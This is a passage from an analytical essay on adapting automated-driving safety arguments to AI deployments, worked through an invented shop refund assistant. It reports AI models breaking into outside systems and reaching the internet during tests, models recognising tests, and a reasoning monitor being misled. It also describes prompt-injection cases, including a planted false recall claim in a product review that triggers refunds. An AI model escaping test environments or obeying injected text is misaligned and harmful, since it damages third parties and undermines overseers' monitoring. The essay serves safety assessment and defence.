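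AI developers have an advantage over engineers who measure traffic. Their records can contain the complete configuration of each deployment on their servers, so they can count combinations of factors directly instead of measuring each factor separately and assuming independence.

The weights reflect frequency, not harm. If 1% of conversations take place in assistants where a failure does 100 times as much harm as elsewhere, those assistants account for about half of the expected harm at equal failure rates. A developer could leave them out of its tests and still report 99% coverage. Developers should therefore list high-harm configurations separately and test them however rare they are.

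The share of conversations under each configuration can also change within a day. If an operator with 10% of all conversations switches from a tested configuration to an untested one, coverage falls from 70% to 60%, although the developer has changed nothing. Motorway traffic also changes, but no single driver can alter a tenth of it at once. An exposure-weighted score therefore needs a date, and the developer has to recalculate it from current records.

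A developer with access to real conversations does not need categories. If it draws 3,000 conversations at random from a period and reviewers find no failures, it can be 95% confident that the average failure rate over that period was below 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, up to 1,000 could still fail each day, and all of them could be in one operator's product.

Such a sample measures the model that held the conversations and is difficult to reuse for testing another model. Hauer and colleagues describe the same problem in driving. A recorded lane change may expose a fault in one system but does not test a more cautious version that never starts the manoeuvre. In a recorded conversation, the customer's second message responds to the old model's first answer. If a new model answers differently, the developer has to simulate the customer's reply.

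### Configurations missing from the logs

The Good-Turing estimate uses the same records, with each deployment assigned to one category. Suppose the developer's log contains 10,000 deployments and 600 configurations appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 600/10,000, so there is about a 6% chance that the next deployment's configuration is not in the log. If the estimate fell to zero, nearly every new deployment would have a configuration already in the log. That would be evidence that the log is complete, but the developer might still not have tested the configurations in it.

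The developer has to count deployments rather than conversations, because all the conversations within one assistant share its configuration, like the thirty recordings of one broken-down lorry. If the 10,000 deployments produced 50 million conversations, counting conversations would make almost every configuration appear many times, and the estimate would be close to zero. Even deployments are not fully independent. If 500 operators copy their settings from the same tutorial, their 500 log entries reflect a single decision.

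The choice of categories affects the estimate even more than it does for traffic. If each distinct operator prompt is its own category, perhaps 9,800 of the 10,000 deployments would be unique, giving a missing mass of 98%, but if prompts are grouped into the six kinds in the example, the missing mass would be close to zero. To use either figure to predict how much unfamiliar behaviour to expect, the developer would first have to show that prompts in the same category lead to similar behaviour, and the results on wording give reason to doubt that they do.

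The grid also hides any feature of a deployment that none of its values describe. If an operator builds an assistant that makes telephone calls, software that must choose one of the five sets of tools may label it "email". The developer needs an "other" category and someone to review the deployments placed in it.

Finally, the estimate assumes that future deployments come from the same mixture as past ones. Driving data has a similar limit, since data recorded in flat country doesn't represent driving in the mountains. But with AI models, new conditions can appear after the data is recorded, when a developer introduces a new kind of tool and thousands of operators connect it within weeks. The old estimate remains correct for the old mixture, but the developer has to start a new count for the new one.

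### Which measures carry over

The verdicts below concern ordinary use of a fixed model version. Deliberate attacks and model updates need further arguments.

| Measure | Verdict | Condition or change for AI deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound for one configuration | Carries over | Independent runs with realistic requests, and a judge whose miss rate the developer has measured |
| Tag-based coverage | Carries over | Shows gaps in a test set, but not which settings occurred together |
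| t-wise coverage | Carries over with a change | Use many wordings for each kind of prompt and state the runs per configuration; treat the suite as a search for faults, not proof that none remain |
| Weighted t-wise coverage | Carries over with a change | As for t-wise coverage, with weights set before testing and higher for settings that can do more harm |
| Time-based and actor-based coverage | Carries over with a change | Count messages and sources of text instead of time and road users |
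| Exposure-weighted coverage | Carries over with a change | Count complete configurations, date the score and list high-harm configurations separately |
| Estimates of unseen categories | Carries over with a change | Count independent deployments, keep an "other" category and start again when the kinds of deployment change |
| Coverage by volume, and inference from neighbouring test points | Does not carry over to prompts | No known distance between texts limits how much the model's behaviour can differ |

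## Which safety arguments hold for AI deployment

A developer that has tested 30 configurations of a customer assistant still has to argue that the other products built on its model are safe enough. Makers of automated vehicles use five arguments to infer safety from test results. Each relies on a premise that may hold for traffic but not for AI models.

| Argument | Premise | Verdict for AI deployment |
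|---|---|---|
| The system is no worse than a competent human | Humans do the same task in the same conditions, and someone can count the harm on both sides | Carries over for single tasks with human records, but not for a model as a whole |
| The residual risk from unknown scenarios is low | Tests contain dangerous conditions about as often as real use does, and no single failure is catastrophic | Carries over for ordinary use and limited harm, but not for attacks or catastrophes |
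| We have addressed every listed hazard | The list contains nearly all serious hazards, and its authors know how people use the system | Carries over with a change: developer and operator each need a list |
| Field indicators will show us when we are wrong | Early signs of harm are visible, and there is time to act on them | Carries over with a change: some of the data must come from outside the model |
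| We expand the domain in stages | Each stage resembles the next, and the developer can go back | Carries over with a change: each model update has to go through the stages again |

### Comparison with a competent human

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because both do the same task on the same streets, and a crash leaves damage that people can see and attribute to a vehicle.

The online shop's assistant can meet these conditions too. Employees paid refunds before the assistant did, and the accounts show what share of those refunds was unjustified. Suppose it was 1%, or 50 in every 5,000. If the assistant pays 38 or fewer unjustified refunds in 5,000, the shop can claim with 95% confidence under the Poisson model that the assistant is more accurate than the employees were. At 500 refunds a day, the comparison takes ten days.

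An assistant that makes as many mistakes on average as the shop's employees can still fail in a worse way. A customer who fools one employee with a forged complaint may fail with the next, but every copy of the assistant is likely to accept the same forgery. The shop therefore has to compare the worst days as well as the averages.

The model as a whole has no human counterpart, since no person answers medical questions, summarises court files and writes advertisements for a million people a day. A developer could compare each answer with what the user would have had without the model, but for a medical question that might be a doctor, a search engine or nothing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) cites the human driver as a common benchmark for automated cars. Its own sketch for a general AI model instead uses an absolute limit, under which the risk is unacceptable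 if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

Harm from advice is also harder to trace than a crash. If a model tells a user that their chest pain isn't urgent, and the user has a heart attack a week later, the hospital record probably won't mention the conversation. Waymo corrected its human crash data for unreported crashes. A developer would need to correct for unreported harm from both the model and the human adviser.

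### Residual risk when users look for weaknesses

Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer uses long, representative driving to argue that unknown hazards are rare enough. Khlaaf objects to any such use of failure rates for software because the methods come from hardware, where parts fail at random, whereas software fails systematically, whenever the conditions for a fault are present. She considers measuring software safety through random failures technically infeasible and a poor way to find the design problems behind failures.

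A systematic fault produces failures at a steady rate if the conditions that trigger it arise at a steady rate, although the rate doesn't identify the cause. When reviewers find no failure in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate therefore holds for conversations of that kind, even though the model has no parts that wear out.

The failure rate is no longer steady when users deliberately look for the conditions that cause a failure. Suppose a certain phrase makes the shop's assistant pay any refund, and honest customers write it once in a billion messages. At 50,000 messages a day, that is about once in 55 years. Then somebody discovers the phrase and posts it online, and 200 people use it the next day. The shop's estimate was correct for honest customers, and neither the model nor the configuration has changed.

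ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. This works for cars because an attacker usually has to break into the electronics or tamper with the road, but an attacker of an AI model can use the same text box as everyone else. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that jailbreaks had easily bypassed safeguards such as refusals. Newer models resist much better, but attackers can keep trying. OpenAI measured a success rate of one in 480 for indirect prompt injections in Astra. At that rate, an attacker making 1,500 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

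A safety argument that covers attacks therefore needs to show that a successful attacker can gain only a limited amount. The shop can ensure this by having its payment software cap each customer's daily refunds. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from adversaries. The refund cap serves both purposes, because here an attack on the model causes harm through the model's actions.

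A developer would need 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a system stays below the limit for catastrophic harm in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Unlike adding cars to a fleet, running more copies of the system does not shorten the test, because the limit applies to the deployed system as a whole. The developer also cannot accept a few such events and learn from them.

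Developers have instead used what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, based on tests indicating that the model could not cause the catastrophe even if it tried. This argument doesn't depend on how often people ask for help with an attack. It requires testers to give the model the best tools, prompts and additional training that users could realistically provide, because these may make it more capable.

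Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to become less central as models improved. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical capabilities in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For such a model, a developer has to argue that safeguards prevent serious harm or that the model reliably refrains from causing it. Both arguments depend on the deployment configuration, so the developer needs evidence from many configurations. It needed little of this evidence while the model was incapable of the harm.

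### Hazard lists with two authors

Prompts like those in UL 4600 can also help AI developers search for hazards, but a complete list of hazards is even less likely than in driving. Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario of a general model individually.

Anthropic found a gap in its list of test scenarios after its models attacked outside systems during security tests in 2026. It had not anticipated this behaviour in its pre-release tests, which had never included a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. The company has since added such a test, and thinks other gaps probably remain. It also built tests from incidents at other companies, so developers can extend their lists without waiting for the same incidents to happen to them.

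However, the developer and operator divide responsibility for listing hazards, so some hazards may be missing from both lists. For example, the developer may assume that the shop's software checks every refund against the order, while the shop assumes that the model does. Each could truthfully say that it had addressed every hazard on its own list, even though neither the software nor the model was checking refunds.

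### A safety performance indicator for the refund tool

AI developers already use something close to the safety performance indicators (SPIs) of UL 4600. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for risk, and key control indicators with required thresholds. If a developer cannot meet the control thresholds, it should pause development or deployment until it has sufficient controls.

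According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

These indicators concern the developer's model. An operator needs one for its own product, such as this invented SPI for the shop's assistant:

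| Element | For the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant pays refunds only to customers who are entitled to them |
| Indicator | Refunds for which the order system shows no return, cancellation or failed delivery |
| Tolerable level | Five a day, or 1% of 500 refunds |
| Alarm | 12 in a day, which would happen by chance about twice a year at the tolerable level |
| Response | Employees approve every refund until they know the cause |

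One Tuesday, the count reaches 12 by noon, and employees take over the approvals. They find that in nine of the conversations, the assistant had retrieved the same product review, which contained a false claim that the product had been recalled. The shop disconnects the reviews and informs the developer, which can look for the same trick in other products.

The safety case gains a sub-claim that text written by outsiders cannot cause a refund. To monitor this claim, the shop's software runs a test conversation with a harmless planted instruction every hour in a copy of the system. Any refund sets off an alarm. At 24 tests a day, the shop would need 125 days without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of these instructions succeeds. The shop will probably want to test much more often before it reconnects the reviews.

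The indicator relies on the order system because the model may be wrong about its own actions. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most worrying of its security incidents, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A car has the same problem when it fails to detect a pedestrian and so records no close pass.

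Attackers can also adapt to a threshold. Someone who obtains two extra €100 refunds a day would set off the daily alarm on only about 3% of days, and could take around €6,000 before the first alarm. The shop can add an alarm for the weekly total, which is 35 at the tolerable level. An alarm set at 50 would go off falsely in about 1% of weeks, and the thief would have nearly an even chance of setting it off each week.

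The hourly tests also assume that refunds in the copy move no real money. The shop can monitor this too, with an alarm that goes off if a test account appears in its real payment records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into the real systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration left test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner had noticed the misconfiguration. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking this recognition and setting blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

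An indicator for the test environment proved useful at OpenAI in September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration and that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running.

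OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in. The new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The company expanded the monitoring after that incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of attack. An alert after half an hour is early enough to stop an attack that takes a day, but too late if the harmful act is a single answer.

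### Stages and model updates

Staged expansion has worked for AI in at least one published case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group inside the company access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access.

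The company could do this because it had few users, could see what they were doing and could withdraw the model. The first stage only partly resembled the next, because OpenAI's employees have different tasks from a retailer's customers and little reason to trick the model into paying refunds. A developer that releases a model for download cannot withdraw it afterwards.

AI developers can use much smaller rollout stages than carmakers can. Suppose a developer sends 1% of a million daily conversations to a new model version for a week and finds no failures in the 70,000 conversations. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.0043%. At full scale, that could still mean up to about 300 failures a week.

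If the developer chooses the 1% at random from all conversations, an operator with 10,000 conversations a day contributes 700 over the week, enough to put an upper bound of about 0.4% on its failure rate. An operator with 100 conversations a week contributes about one. The developer could instead move 1% of operators entirely to the new version, which would provide good evidence about those operators' configurations but none about the rest.

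Every model update raises this question again, because it combines a new model with thousands of old operator prompts. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way, when new prediction software interacted with an old rule. If an update makes 0.1% of 10,000 deployments unsafe, ten products become unsafe on the same day. The developer may not know which ten, and their operators haven't changed anything that would lead them to run new tests.

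OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI commits to check at least every six months whether its model reports need updating. OpenAI must revise the reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This trigger is sensible, but operators build many of the integrations, and OpenAI may not hear about them.

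Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case should state which changes it covers and which require a new one. Their sketch includes a buffer for a year's expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolds. A buffer suits capabilities because a developer can test whether the model would stay below a danger threshold even if it improved somewhat. It is less useful for behaviour, which an update can change in either direction. For example, an update might make the shop's assistant more willing to pay false claims, or cause it to start refusing valid ones.

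Operators could check for changes in a new model version themselves if the developer kept the old version available for a few weeks. If the new version completed 300 test conversations without a failure, an operator could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate in conversations like those tested is below 1%.

### Deployment context in AI safety cases

A safety case for an AI model could bring these arguments together, but most proposals describe deployment only in general terms. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to specify its operational context, whose key elements include who can access the model and how. In their sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations of the usage policy. The sketch doesn't specify operators' prompts, tools or retrieved material. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that such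 a broad scope makes safety hard to assure, and that developers may need separate cases for specific applications.

Developers' policies have tended to organise safety arguments by type of risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy from that year, which requires an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Such a case can cover one danger thoroughly without stating the configurations in which its evidence holds.

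In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie the claim of acceptable safety to deployment "in a given context". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), deployment decisions are difficult because developers are uncertain about their models' downstream effects and can release models in many ways.

OpenAI has begun with training, which comes before deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not apply to internal or external deployment. Starting with training is reasonable after incidents in which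 models caused harm before release, but a well-run training process can still produce a model that fails with a particular operator's tools.

By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The scheme treats external deployment as a single stage, whether the model is a chatbot without tools or an agent that can spend money.

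A two-part safety case could fill this gap. The developer would state the conditions under which its evidence holds, for example that software outside the model limits every payment. The operator would then show that its product meets those conditions and add evidence about its own prompt and tools. This would also expose the unchecked refunds, because the shop would have to confirm that its software compares refunds with the orders.

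### The case for transfer and the case against

The best reason to use the driving arguments is that an operator can make an AI deployment as narrow as a motorway ODD. The shop's assistant does one job, its mistakes cost a known amount, and the shop can compare it with records of employees' work. The shop can also keep complete records, test a new version on a few conversations, and switch the refund tool off within minutes. For this product, the shop may be able to satisfy the premises of all five arguments better than a carmaker can.

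But good safety cases from the operators are not enough for the developer to justify releasing the model. An attacker can open an account with the developer directly or choose the least protected product. If 999 of 1,000 operators limit what the model can do, the attacker can use the product of the one that doesn't. The developer therefore needs its own safety argument for the worst configuration it permits, however few people use it.

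The main reason not to apply driving safety arguments to AI models is that attackers study a model's safeguards and change their methods, whereas road conditions such as rain don't change in response to safety tests. On this view, a failure rate measured last month may be worthless today, and using the mathematics of driving safety gives developers a false sense of precision.

The objection is sound for estimates of how often something will happen, but two of the driving methods do not depend on them. A payment limit holds whatever the attacker writes, and a small first stage of deployment limits the damage even if the attack is new. Operators can also use frequency estimates for honest mistakes, which occur whether or not anyone attacks.

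These methods cannot contain harm that is done as soon as the model answers, such as when it gives usable instructions for a weapon. A payment limit does not apply, and the developer cannot take the answer back, so it has to show that the model lacks the knowledge or that the safeguards reliably block such answers. For dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced system should not be deployed until its developer can make an adequate safety case. OpenAI says it is holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.
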